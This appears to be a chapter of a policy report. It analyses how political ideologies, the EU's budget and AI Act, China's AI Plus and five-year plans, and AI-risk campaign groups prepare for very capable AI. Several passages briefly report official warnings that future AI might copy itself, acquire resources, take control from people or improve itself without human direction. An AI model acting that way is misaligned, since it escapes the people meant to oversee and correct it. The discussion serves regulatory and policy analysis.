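Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, thinks right-wing politics is better equipped than left-wing politics to deal with the rise of AI. He means right-wing ideas, of which he discusses three, rather than the policies of the Republican Party.

The first is scepticism about equality. Ngo starts from the philosopher Nathan Cofnas's claim that left-wing egalitarianism depends on a taboo against discussing differences in cognitive ability between groups. That claim is very controversial, but Ngo's point about AI doesn't depend on it. The gap between ordinary people and much more capable minds would be far larger than any gap between people, so a society would need institutions that work even when its members' abilities are extremely unequal. One reader answered that the left already has such a principle in Marx's "From each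 according to their ability, to each according to their need", which takes unequal abilities for granted. This is a good objection, because people can have equal claims to a decent life without having equal talents.

Ngo's second idea is protectionism. When a small country opens its markets to a much larger one, it usually gets richer at first but may gradually lose control of its own affairs. He expects the whole human economy to be in the same position relative to AI-run companies. He therefore thinks governments should restrict how such companies operate within their borders, and that slower growth would be worth accepting in a society that AI has already made rich and unsettled.

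Several readers objected that countries which slow down may fall behind those that don't. One compared protectionist democracies to China under the Qing dynasty, which restricted foreign trade and then lost its dominance to much smaller industrial countries. AI could produce a similar reversal in months or years instead of decades. Ngo had anticipated this objection. He thinks the United States and China together are strong enough to stop anyone else from deploying AI that seeks power, so the main obstacle is a lack of trust between the two. His protectionism therefore depends on a deal much like Plan A's, and the administration's language of dominance makes such a deal harder to reach.

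Ngo's third idea is national conservatism. He quotes Vance's description of America as a group of people with a shared history and a common future, and argues that a government should put those people ahead of efficiency. Otherwise a country could win the AI race and leave its citizens worse off. A fully automated America might have the world's strongest army and largest economy, and its leaders might no longer need American workers, soldiers or taxpayers. This distinction between a country's success and its citizens' welfare is more useful than Ngo's other two ideas, and it counts against the administration he might be expected to favour. "Dominance" describes how the country is doing, and the administration's only stated reason for thinking that citizens will share in it is Vance's promise that AI will never replace people.

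A reader who preferred classical liberalism argued that no other framework lets people with very different values live together peacefully, and that every restriction on their freedom needs a fresh justification. Another reader replied that liberalism works because people gain from trading with one another, and that they might no longer gain if AI could do all the work. It would then matter much more whether AIs, or their owners, valued human lives for their own sake. This is a serious problem for liberals, but drawing a boundary around the nation doesn't solve it, since a company's American owners could neglect American workers too.

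The most practical objection concerns redistribution. One reader pointed out that advanced AI requires strong redistribution within and between countries, while right-wing parties in many countries cut taxes and welfare and side with big business. Ngo's national conservative could support a citizen's dividend as a duty to fellow Americans, but the best-known bill to pay one in 2026 came from the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders.

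## The European Union and China

Short terms could explain why American politicians plan so little for very capable AI, since most of the benefits of preparing might come after they leave office. The European Union and China allow a rough test of this explanation, because both publish plans that look ten or more years ahead. The European Commission proposes EU laws and budgets, but elected national governments and the European Parliament have to agree to them. China's Communist Party faces no competitive elections. If short terms were the main obstacle, China should take very capable AI more seriously in its plans than the EU does.

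### A forecast in a budget speech

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, argued on 20 May 2025 that the EU's long-term budget was too rigid (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*). Negotiators had fixed 90% of it in advance and kept less than 4% flexible. AI was her first example of what they had failed to foresee. She said that when they drew up the budget in 2019 and 2020, people thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050, but now "we expect this to happen already next year."

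Few political leaders have named such an early date, but von der Leyen's timeline is poor by the standards set out at the start. She gave no probability, and "approach human reasoning" could describe anything from a good chatbot to AGI. She was more careful three months earlier in Paris, in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, where she said only that "some expect" such models within a year.

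Critics wanted to know where the forecast came from. After what they described as a lengthy process, the Commission disclosed that it had relied on statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI. On 10 November 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties published an open letter asking von der Leyen to retract the claim. The letter initially had 73 signatories, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025), and the number passed 200 within a week. The signatories called the executives' forecasts "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology", according to the copy of the letter in *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), a Czech blog post. They also wanted the Commission to seek impartial scientific evidence.

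The signatories were right to criticise the Commission's sources. Three executives whose companies profit from high expectations are a weak basis for a public forecast, and the Commission could have consulted surveys of researchers or independent forecasting groups. But this doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. By the end of 2026, AI had won a forecasting tournament against hundreds of entrants, so it seems to have at least approached human reasoning. The signatories had a stronger case that the Commission was too certain than that it was wrong about where AI was heading.

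In an earlier speech to the European Parliament, VOV World reports, von der Leyen proposed an international panel on AI, modelled on the one that assesses climate science, which could provide better evidence. The United Nations agreed to create a scientific panel in August 2025, too late to inform her budget speech.

A spokesperson answered that the Commission wasn't predicting human-level AI for the following year, only noting that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested. This is hard to reconcile with the words "we expect". RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* also quotes a more useful part of the answer: "Responsible planning is not guessing the future, it's preparing for different scenarios." A planner can accept that without sharing von der Leyen's timeline, and it is a fair standard for judging the budget she was defending.

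### The budget for 2028 to 2034

Two months after the speech, the European Commission's *A dynamic EU Budget for the priorities of the future* (2025) proposed spending €1.98 trillion over seven years, or 1.26% of the EU's national income. The proposal includes the flexibility von der Leyen wanted. It would leave a larger share of the money unallocated and make it easier to move funds between programmes. In a severe crisis, the EU could also borrow money and lend it to member states. These measures would help if AI suddenly put millions of people out of work.

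However, the Commission justifies the flexibility with the pandemic, the war in Ukraine, energy shortages and natural disasters. The case for it would be just as strong without any belief about AI. In its chapters on spending and flexibility, the Commission doesn't mention AGI or describe any scenario with human-level AI. It reaches the second degree of incorporation by listing AI beside space and quantum technology as something Europe should invest in, and by calling for more of the "AI gigafactories" that Germany's coalition hopes to attract.

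In another document that spring, the AI Continent plan, the Commission had said it expected the next generation of models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence" (AGI). *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025) quotes this passage and objects that such speculation is driving public spending, including a plan to triple Europe's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. If this is right, the expectation of AGI did influence policy, but mainly by giving the Commission another reason to build an industry. It didn't lead to a review of regional aid or farmers' income support, both of which the Commission wanted to keep predictable.

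In one small example, the Commission asked for 2,500 additional posts in the first three years, partly because new duties, including work on AI, had stretched the EU's institutions to their limits. It expected to become more efficient through simpler rules and fewer programmes. An employer that expected software to approach human reasoning within a year would at least ask how many officials it would need in 2034. It might still need 2,500 more, since somebody has to supervise the software and enforce the new laws.

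Fast growth would also shrink the budget relative to the economy. The Commission would adjust its spending ceilings if inflation fell below 1% or rose above 3%, but not if the economy grew unusually fast. If AI raised yearly growth from 1.5% to 10% at the start of 2028, Europe's economy would be about 76% larger than planned by the end of 2034. A budget set at 1.26% of national income would then equal about 0.7%. Governments could agree to spend more, but they would have to renegotiate a deal that takes them years to reach.

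EU leaders had not agreed on the next budget by the end of November 2026. António Costa, who chairs the national leaders' meetings, had proposed cutting the total by €204 billion, or about 10%. Successive proposals reduced the competitiveness fund, which covers research and technology including AI, from €409 billion to €362 billion and then €340 billion. Money for regional development fell by less than 1% from the Commission's figure, and farm spending stayed at about €294 billion, according to the Slovenian news report *Evropski svet predlaga za 204 milijarde evrov manjši proračun EU*. Costa's figure for competitiveness was still 120% above the current budget's, according to The Brussels Times' *Costa proposes EU funding shifts with spending hikes and revenue reforms*. The leaders were cutting a planned increase while protecting programmes that already had recipients.

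The talks broke up early on 27 November, which Euronews' *EU summit ends in disarray as leaders cling to red lines* (2026) blamed on the positions leaders refused to give up. Germany and Sweden wanted a smaller budget with more for defence, while Spain and Italy wanted more for farms and regions. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders fail to agree on seven-year budget*, President Emmanuel Macron said he couldn't conclude negotiations after 31 December because of France's approaching presidential election. His deadline put pressure on the others to settle quickly, but it doesn't explain why the Commission's original proposal contained no AI scenario.

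### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act came to cover powerful models almost by accident. The Commission's original proposal, in April 2021, sought to regulate AI according to its use. A spam filter would face few rules, while software that ranked job applicants or helped a doctor choose a treatment would count as "high-risk" and need documentation, testing and human oversight. A few uses, such as social scoring by governments, would be illegal.

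This approach works badly for a model built for no particular use. The same chatbot can write a poem, screen applicants or explain a medical scan, and its developer may not know which of these a customer plans to use it for. National governments had begun to add rules for general-purpose AI in 2022, and ChatGPT's release that November made the problem much more urgent. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to put duties on the developers of "foundation models", large models that other companies build products on.

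Companies objected at once, complaining in an *Open letter to the representatives of the European Commission* that the Parliament's version would heavily regulate foundation models "regardless of their use cases". France, Germany and Italy then argued for self-regulation, partly to protect young European developers such as France's Mistral. The compromise of December 2023 has two tiers. Developers of any general-purpose model must document it and respect copyright. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the Commission can change that threshold as methods improve.

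In the Act's preamble, legislators even mention models that copy themselves and problems of control. Because they considered dangers well beyond biased hiring software, the Act belongs at the third degree. It was still a draft when ChatGPT appeared, so they could add a chapter on such models. Had the Commission proposed the law two years earlier, they might already have passed it without one.

The next dispute was over the timetable. Duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and most duties for high-risk systems were due a year later. Bloomberg Law's *ASML, Airbus, Mistral Ask EU to Delay Start of AI Act Rules* (2025) reported that in July 2025 more than 45 organisations, including Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked for a two-year pause that would also have covered the most powerful models. Industry's main practical argument was that the technical standards, which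 tell companies in detail how to comply, weren't ready. Without them, a company can't be sure its tests are good enough.

Supporters of the Act replied in the 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) that industry representatives were mainly responsible for the late standards. The Commission was late too. It published its draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk on 19 May 2026, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Joint Cross-Institutional Initiative on the Draft EU Guidelines* (2026), about eleven weeks before companies were due to follow them.

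The EU responded to the problem by postponing the duties. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, delayed duties for uses such as hiring, credit and education by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027. It delayed duties for AI in products that already have safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts, by a year, to 2 August 2028. In a letter published as Amnesty International's *Safeguard the AI Act*, campaigners accused the Commission of going beyond the "technical changes" it had promised. They were especially worried by its plan to let companies skip registration if they judged their own systems not to be high-risk. EDRi's *Safeguard the AI Act* (2026), a copy of the same letter, credits the Parliament and national governments with restoring registration, though with less information for the public.

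How much the delay matters depends on the forecast. If Lifland and colleagues are right, AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks has a roughly even chance of arriving before the rules on AI in hiring take effect. The Forecasting Research Institute's median estimates imply a chance of only a few per cent, which makes waiting for good standards look sensible.

The delay doesn't affect the duties for general-purpose models, which matter more for the largest dangers. But it fits badly with von der Leyen's statement. If she expected AI to approach human reasoning in 2026, her Commission had a reason to finish the standards sooner or replace them with simpler temporary rules. Instead, the product rules will start more than seven years after the Commission proposed them. An AI company can release many generations of models in that time, so a legislature that waits for very capable AI before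 drafting a law will probably be too late.

### China's "AI Plus" policy

China's government published its own long-range AI policy in August 2025. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), translated by Georgetown University, is the central government's instruction to every ministry and province to carry out "AI Plus" and meet three deadlines. AI Plus means adding AI to existing activities in six fields: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation.

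| Date | Target |
|---|---|
| 2027 | AI widely used in all six fields; over 70% adoption of new smart devices and AI agents |
| 2030 | Over 90% adoption; the "intelligent economy" a major source of growth |
| 2035 | China fully in a new stage of "intelligent economy" and "smart society" |

An AI agent is software that carries out tasks by itself, such as booking a journey or processing an invoice. The State Council sets high adoption targets but doesn't define them. Its examples of smart devices include phones, cars, watches and household appliances, so 70% could mean that most people own a phone with some AI in it. It could also mean that 70% of companies have given real work to agents, which would be a much larger change. None of the targets concerns what AI will be able to do, and AGI doesn't appear in the policy.

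The State Council expects people to keep working. It wants AI to create jobs, fill positions where workers are scarce and take over dangerous ones. Where AI threatens employment, officials are to assess the risk, retrain people and steer investment towards fields that create many jobs. The policy contains no income support for people whose work disappears. Chueri and Törnberg also found this combination of adoption and training most often in democratic parliaments.

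The State Council predicts "revolutionary leaps" in productive forces and profound changes in the relations of production, but its measures are mostly ordinary industrial policy: more computing power, better data, open-source models and long-term investors. In Marxist theory, the relations of production include who owns the factories and who works in them, so the phrase could have introduced a plan to share the ownership of AI. The state will put capital into AI companies, but the State Council doesn't propose to pay citizens from the returns.

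The safety section of AI Plus covers models whose reasoning nobody can inspect, false answers and biased algorithms, and calls for monitoring and emergency response systems. Other official bodies have gone further. In September 2024, a national standards committee warned that future AI might copy itself, acquire resources and try to take control from people. China therefore reaches the third degree in its work on safety, while AI Plus is mainly at the second. KrASIA similarly interprets the policy as a decision to treat AI as infrastructure and a driver of productivity.

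### The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030

Five-year plans cover the whole economy, so they are a better test than a policy on AI alone. The Communist Party's Central Committee adopted recommendations for the new plan in October 2025, and the National People's Congress, China's legislature, approved the full plan the following March. The Central Committee called for breakthroughs in AI theory and core technology, more computing power and the full implementation of AI Plus. It wanted China to lead in applying AI to industry and listed robots with AI, brain–computer interfaces, quantum technology and nuclear fusion as new sources of growth, but it did not mention AGI.

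Outside the passages on technology, the Central Committee planned for an ordinary future. It kept its goal of raising income per person to that of a mid-ranking developed country by 2035. Xi Jinping had said in 2020 that China could double its economy by 2035, which requires growth of about 4.7% a year. That would be impressive for a country with a shrinking workforce, but China grew faster for most of the past four decades without advanced AI. The Central Committee also wanted officials to monitor how new technology affects employment, which is useful however quickly AI advances.

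Pensions are the clearest example. In January 2025 China began gradually raising its retirement ages, a change the Central Committee endorsed. Over fifteen years, the age will rise from 60 to 63 for men and from 50 to 55 or from 55 to 58 for women. From 2030 the minimum period of contributions will also rise gradually, from 15 years to 20. These changes are a serious attempt to deal with an ageing population, but very capable AI could undermine them. If AI did most office work by 2035, a 60-year-old clerk might have no job to stay in for another three years, and younger workers might struggle to complete 20 years of contributions.

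These policies put the recommendations at the second degree. A government at the fourth degree might still have raised the retirement age, since China's workforce is shrinking regardless of AI, but it would probably have included a review or a second source of pension funding.

### What Beijing expects

The simplest interpretation is that Chinese leaders don't expect AGI soon. They have set targets for adoption, are preparing for labour shortages, and expect growth to stay within its past range. Beijing's decision to discourage companies from buying Nvidia's H200 chips is also consistent with this view. A government that expected a long contest could accept slower progress in order to build up its own chip industry, but it would have much more to lose by turning down computing power if it thought decisive AI was four years away.

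The other interpretation is that published plans reveal little about what leaders expect. AI Plus is guidance for provincial officials on spreading existing technology, and a ministry that wanted to build AGI wouldn't need their help. Announcing such a project could alarm Washington and lead to tighter export controls. Beijing could also have refused the H200s because it feared hidden surveillance equipment or a sudden supply cutoff.

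Chinese leaders certainly know about the idea. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making group, told officials to attach importance to developing *tongyong* AI. The term is usually translated as "artificial general intelligence" but can also mean general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT, so the instruction is weaker evidence of this than the English translation suggests. Chinese companies are more explicit. Alibaba's chief executive said in September 2025 that AGI was certain to arrive and that the real goal was superintelligence. According to a commentary in the South China Morning Post, AI Plus stops short of pursuing AGI, but its support for basic research on models suggests wider ambitions. That support covers several technical approaches at once, a reasonable hedge for a government that doesn't know which will lead to AGI.

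Secrecy could explain why China has published no AGI programme, but it could not explain the pension reform. Beijing could have tied the retirement age to employment, or put more shares of state-owned companies into the pension funds, and presented either change as a response to ageing without revealing anything about a secret laboratory. So the plans are fairly good evidence that the government hasn't based its domestic policy on very capable AI arriving soon, but much weaker evidence about what its leaders privately believe.

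Later policies have kept the same emphasis. Under the follow-on plan for factories, *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (translated by CSET), officials are to select 1,000 model companies for others to copy. This would be a good way to speed up adoption if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that slow-moving organisations hold AI back.

### Long plans without elections

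The table below compares the main dates with the two forecasts used earlier for 30-year policies. The shorter forecast has a median four years after 2026, and the longer one gives a 40% chance of very capable AI within 24 years.

| Year | What the plans schedule | Chance that very capable AI has arrived: short forecast | Long forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | EU rules on AI in hiring and credit; China's 70% adoption target | 16% | 2% |
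| 2028 | EU rules on AI in products | 29% | 4% |
| 2030 | End of China's five-year plan; 90% adoption target | 50% | 8% |
| 2034 | End of the EU's next budget | 75% | 16% |
| 2035 | China's "smart society" | 79% | 17% |
| 2039 | Last increase in China's retirement ages | 89% | 24% |

The newest forecast from Lifland and colleagues would raise the short column further. But even the long forecast gives about a one-in-six chance that very capable AI arrives before the EU's budget ends. The Commission proposed emergency loans for crises whose nature it couldn't predict, so a one-in-six chance should be enough to justify at least one scenario.

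Both governments can plan far ahead. The EU has a climate target for 2050 and proposes to spend at least 35% of its new budget on climate and the environment. China has started a fifteen-year pension reform that is unpopular with many workers. Yet neither has made very capable AI a premise of its wider programme. Short electoral terms can't be the whole explanation, because China's government doesn't have to win elections.

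Electoral pressures could still be part of the reason for slow planning in Europe, where leaders had to bargain over farm subsidies with a French election approaching. In China, officials' promotions depend partly on meeting targets, and a provincial governor can much more easily report that 70% of local firms use AI agents than that the province is ready for something that hasn't happened. The governor may have as little reason as an elected politician to prepare for an event with an uncertain date.

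## Campaigners on AI risk turn to mass politics

The people who have expected very capable AI the longest are mostly rationalists, effective altruists and AI safety researchers. Until recently, few of them tried to win over voters or parties, which may have helped keep the subject out of politics. Governments may leave very capable AI out of their plans because they doubt it is near, but such doubt can't explain why so few of these people sought political support.

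### The case for staying out

Rationalists are a loose community of people who want to reason better, and many of them write on the website LessWrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, was warning about superintelligence long before ChatGPT. In February 2007, in *Politics Is The Mind-Killer*, he argued that people evolved to treat political disputes as matters of life and death. As a result, he said, once people have picked a side, they defend every argument for it, and admitting that an opponent has a point feels like treachery.

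Yudkowsky suggested only that anyone who needed a political example to teach reasoning should take one from the distant past. Many readers turned this into a broader rule against party politics, though not against political ideas. One commenter found even this rule odd in a community that discussed how a superintelligence should combine everyone's values, because any way of combining them needs something like a voting system.

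The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade urging elite institutions to take seriously the existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that it causes humanity to die out or permanently lose control of its future. Many of the people they supported found jobs in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Focusing on elites was reasonable when a few hundred people made most of the important decisions about AI and hardly any voters had heard of it.

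Campaigners also feared that an issue associated with one party would become harder to legislate on. If Democrats made AI safety their cause, Republican voters might see it as a Democratic obsession, and a Republican senator who supported a testing law would risk losing the next primary. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will have 56 seats after the 2026 elections, so they will need at least four Republicans. To override a veto from President Trump with every member voting, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

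This reasoning is sound for a bill close to passing. It is less useful for getting a bill written, because a politician who can't win votes with an issue has little reason to spend time on it.

### Ngo's third wave

Richard Ngo, whose defence of right-wing ideas was discussed earlier, told effective altruists at a 2024 conference in Boston that they needed to think much harder about politics. He divided the history of effective altruism and AI safety into three waves.

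1. From about 2005 to 2013, small groups in Oxford and on blogs worked out the main ideas. They needed people who would follow an argument beyond what others found respectable.
2. Donors and researchers then began to act on the ideas. They set up foundations and safety teams, and some helped to start OpenAI. They aimed for a few enormous successes, because a start-up that fails only loses its money. They also needed firm rules against deceit.
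3. More recently they have begun to affect whole countries, through safety summits, government institutes and laws. A bad law can do as much harm as a good one does good, so ambition is no longer enough, and people need good judgement and character.

Ngo cited environmentalism as a warning. He blamed environmentalists for causing climate change by blocking nuclear power, and thought AI safety campaigners could do comparable damage by concentrating AI in a few hands, obstructing safety research with badly written rules, or worsening relations between the United States and China. He expected nearly everyone to worry about AI as it improved, but thought that perhaps half of the people trying to make it safe would then be making things worse, and that nobody would know which half.

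He predicted a split between people who want central control of AI, because they fear it will let terrorists or other small groups do enormous harm, and people who want to spread it widely, because they fear that one government or company will control it. He associated the first camp with Democrats and the second with Republicans. He wanted institutions that both camps could trust, with checks and balances as strong as those in the American constitution.

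Several readers of the transcript objected to its politics. One, a critic of environmentalists, said that such an extreme account of them would lose listeners over a side issue. Ngo replied that he had been polemical on purpose, to make people see a pattern instead of isolated mistakes, but accepted that the example had probably hurt his case. Another reader checked his claim that regulation explained why America's economy had grown by 55% since 2000 and the EU's by only 35%. America's population had grown by about 20% over that period and the EU's by about 5%. If America's population had grown only as much as the EU's, its economy would have grown by about 36%, so population growth explains almost all of the gap.

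A reader raised the most important objection, that the left also fears concentrated power, as its campaigns to break up technology companies show. Events have supported this objection. Sanders's main complaint about AI is that a few billionaires control it, while Bannon, on the populist right, wants the president to restrain the companies directly. The Trump administration's dislike of regulation fits Ngo's division better. Ngo was also asking for better political thinking and did not propose a mass movement.

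### Sapiens First

The founder of Sapiens First, a new campaign group, argued in 2026 for a mass movement on AI risk. The founder had worked in the animal rights movement and then at Constellation, an AI safety research centre in Berkeley, and believes that superintelligence is extremely near and that politicians aren't ready. Trump and Gavin Newsom, California's Democratic governor, have both wavered on AI safety, and even a united government might cope as badly as America's did with Covid-19. The founder argues that politicians change course when a movement makes them. Because populist anger about AI is growing anyway, the founder thinks campaigners should help to direct it, even alongside people whose other views they find repellent, as Alexei Navalny did when he worked with white supremacists against Vladimir Putin.

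The historical evidence is weaker than the founder suggests. Navalny's alliances did not bring down Putin. The founder credits the Civil Rights Act of 1964 to a movement that pushed a conservative president into action, but the president was Lyndon Johnson, a Democrat who declared war on poverty that same year. The movement mattered, but 27 of the 33 Republican senators also voted for the act, and cautious campaigners on AI are afraid of losing that kind of support.

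The group's aim to "democratize AI" also leaves difficult policy choices unresolved. It could mean public ownership of AI companies, a public vote on whether to build superintelligence, or free release of the best models, which would make a ban on superintelligence much harder to enforce. Even if Ngo exaggerated, his account of environmentalism is a warning for this plan, since a movement can win and still get the policy wrong.

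The founder's best argument is that populist anger will grow whether or not campaigners get involved. If so, staying away won't keep AI out of party politics and will only let others decide what the anger is about.

### Asking the public

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit founded in 2014, had already begun to appeal to the public. Its Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". The institute later counted 134,015 signatures. The second condition would let the public block even a superintelligence that scientists consider safe, but the statement doesn't specify how to measure public support.

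In March 2026 the institute went further with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of 33 principles. It was signed by 313 organisations and 908 individuals, including Bannon, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division. The Future of Life Institute (2026) launched the declaration with a public campaign in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, all due to elect a senator that November.

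The institute also commissioned a poll of 1,004 likely voters, published as *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026). It found that 80% preferred human control with strong oversight, while 10% preferred fast, lightly regulated development. It also found that 69% wanted to prohibit superintelligence until it was proven safe. A campaign's own poll deserves some suspicion, especially when the campaign chooses the pairs of opposing statements offered to respondents, since few people would pick the one that leaves out safety.

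A poll like this also reveals little about how much the issue matters to voters. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible worries about AI, below lost jobs and damage to human relationships. The two results are compatible, because a voter can favour a ban on superintelligence and still choose a candidate for other reasons. They may explain why the declaration covers children, privacy and jobs as well as human extinction.

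### ControlAI and the missing British law

ControlAI, a campaign group, has focused on members of parliament. British politicians who sign its *Campaign Statement* agree that specialised AI is good for growth and public services, that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and that the government should deliver the binding regulation it promised for the most powerful systems. They don't ask for a ban, but those who sign the stronger Canadian version call for Canada to negotiate an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence, with inspections.

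By May 2026, 125 legislators supported the British statement. Of these, 93 sat in Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, put the total at more than 125 in late July. The supporters in the Commons, about 46 members, are an impressive number for such an unusual cause but only 7% of the chamber.

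ControlAI won most of its 125 supporters over in person, holding more than 160 meetings with politicians. Its British subscribers also sent over 10,000 emails to politicians and journalists, but *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* credits these with only about five to ten supporters. ControlAI is therefore still using the old method of persuading influential people in private, but with politicians instead of officials. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) credits the group's work with a series of hearings on superintelligence in the Canadian parliament and two debates in the House of Lords.

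Even so, Britain had no law on frontier AI, the most capable models, by early December 2026. The government was still arguing in December 2025 that existing rules were enough, despite Labour's manifesto promise, according to Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI*. The next prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at cabinet meetings, but his government couldn't agree on how far new rules should go or which risks they should address, according to Breese's (2026) October article, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*.

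Four days later, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and proposed amending a cybersecurity bill already before parliament to cover the risk of losing control of AI. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, objected that he had offered no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. Smith (2026) then reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* a much stronger clause, which would let the government inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Burnham's office did not mention such a clause when it summarised the bill in December.

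In November a House of Commons committee listed ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the government has no statutory right of access to models and no power to stop a dangerous one. Burnham responded to the wider alarm at the start of December in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, warning that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, which he called a "dangerous tipping point". He set up a cabinet committee on AI and proposed an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, for Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027, but he still didn't announce a frontier AI bill.

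Ignorance of the risk is therefore unlikely to explain the delay. Part of the reason is probably that the developers are abroad. The AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, depends on access to American models. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported that the Trump administration had for a time blocked testing outside the United States. A minister might reasonably fear that a strict law would end the institute's access again. Amending the cybersecurity bill was also quicker than writing a new one, and Labour still wanted AI companies to invest in Britain.

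ControlAI's own proposals face the same limit. It advised on an amendment, supported by more than ten MPs, that would let the government shut down data centres in Britain during an AI emergency. Such a shutdown might help if a dangerous model had copied itself to a British data centre, but it wouldn't stop a model running in Texas.

### Sanders and Bannon on one stage

On 15 September 2026 the Future of Life Institute held a Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. According to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026), nearly 300 people came, including clergy, film stars and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. Sanders spoke first and Bannon directly after him.

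Sanders and Bannon agreed that the AI companies had too much power and that somebody had to restrain them. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and send Chinese researchers home from American laboratories. Sanders was about to introduce a bill and wanted Congress to act. Bannon thought Congress would take too long and said that the restraint "is going to have to be executive action" (Stan, 2026, *Hit the brakes*).

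The disagreement over China affects the coalition's main aim. An American pause is much safer if China pauses too, and each side would need inspectors to check that the other had stopped. The two approaches can be combined, for example by withholding chips until China signs, but a government that had expelled every Chinese researcher and ended all exchange of knowledge would find an inspection treaty harder to negotiate. House Speaker Mike Johnson used this weakness against both camps, arguing that a moratorium would let China overtake America.

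The declaration is a better guide than the speeches to what the wider coalition accepts.

| Subject | What signatories accept | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | No development without scientific consensus and public support | Who decides, and what to do if another country continues |
| Liability | Developers answer for defects, and executives can face criminal charges over catastrophes | How a victim would prove the cause |
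| Children | Safety tests before companies release chatbots | How safe is safe enough |
| Bailouts | None for AI companies | What happens to a bankrupt company's dangerous models |
| Prosperity | Share AI's benefits broadly | Whether through taxes, wages, public ownership or lower prices |
| Work | Democratic support for major changes | Who pays people whose jobs disappear |

The principles are most specific where Congress could act without changing any other policy. They are vaguer about money because their potential supporters disagree about economic policy. In *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, published in The Blaze, a conservative writer shared nearly all of Sanders's fears, including the loss of 100 million jobs, but had spent years opposing his healthcare plans and expected to disagree with him quickly over solutions. The research arm of the AFL-CIO, America's main trade union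 federation, supported only the "spirit" of the principles. It added eight demands, including stronger collective bargaining, and warned against treating AI adoption as inevitable.

This is an alliance on one issue rather than a political programme. On the scale used for the parties, it reaches the third degree of incorporation. A signatory could keep every view they hold on pensions, immigration and schools, and the principle of shared prosperity would change a budget only if somebody decided how to share it. Such an alliance can still be powerful, especially when its aim is to stop something. When the Senate rejected the ban on state AI laws in 2025, for example, senators didn't have to agree on what the states should do.

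### Do partisan messengers divide opinion?

Putting Sanders and Bannon on the same stage is also an attempt to keep the issue from becoming identified with one party. Nobody appears to have published an experiment on whether this works for AI. The Future of Life Institute's poll tested statements but not the effect of who made them. A researcher could describe the same testing law to four random groups of voters, attributing it to Sanders, Bannon, both or nobody, and compare how Democrats and Republicans respond.

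Experiments on other subjects give the cautious campaigners some support. In studies of welfare policy that the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen published in 2003, American students tended to favour whichever plan their party supported, and the plan's content made little difference once they knew the party's position. Welfare was an old dispute, though, and voters in 2026 were hearing conflicting views about AI. Trump called AI risk a hoax, while Bannon, one of his best-known allies, called AI the defining issue of the age. The institute's poll was taken seven months before Trump's remark, so it can't show whether his supporters have since adopted his view.

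Politicians, at least, hadn't yet split cleanly along party lines on the issue. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that Sanders' position didn't fit the usual left–right spectrum. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's analysis published two weeks after the elections, found members of both parties behind bills that would require frontier developers to adopt safety frameworks. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) also expected some Republicans to help. But Democrats will now lead the effort in Congress against a Republican president, which campaigners had wanted to avoid.

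### Would an earlier campaign have worked?

Campaigners who expected very capable AI could have gone to the public much sooner, but doing so probably wouldn't have achieved much before ChatGPT. Andrew Yang's warnings about automation had won him few votes in 2020, and superintelligence would have been harder to explain than self-driving lorries. The campaigners' work with officials did bring results. When Rishi Sunak became interested in the issue in 2023, experts were ready to staff a government institute that could test the most powerful models.

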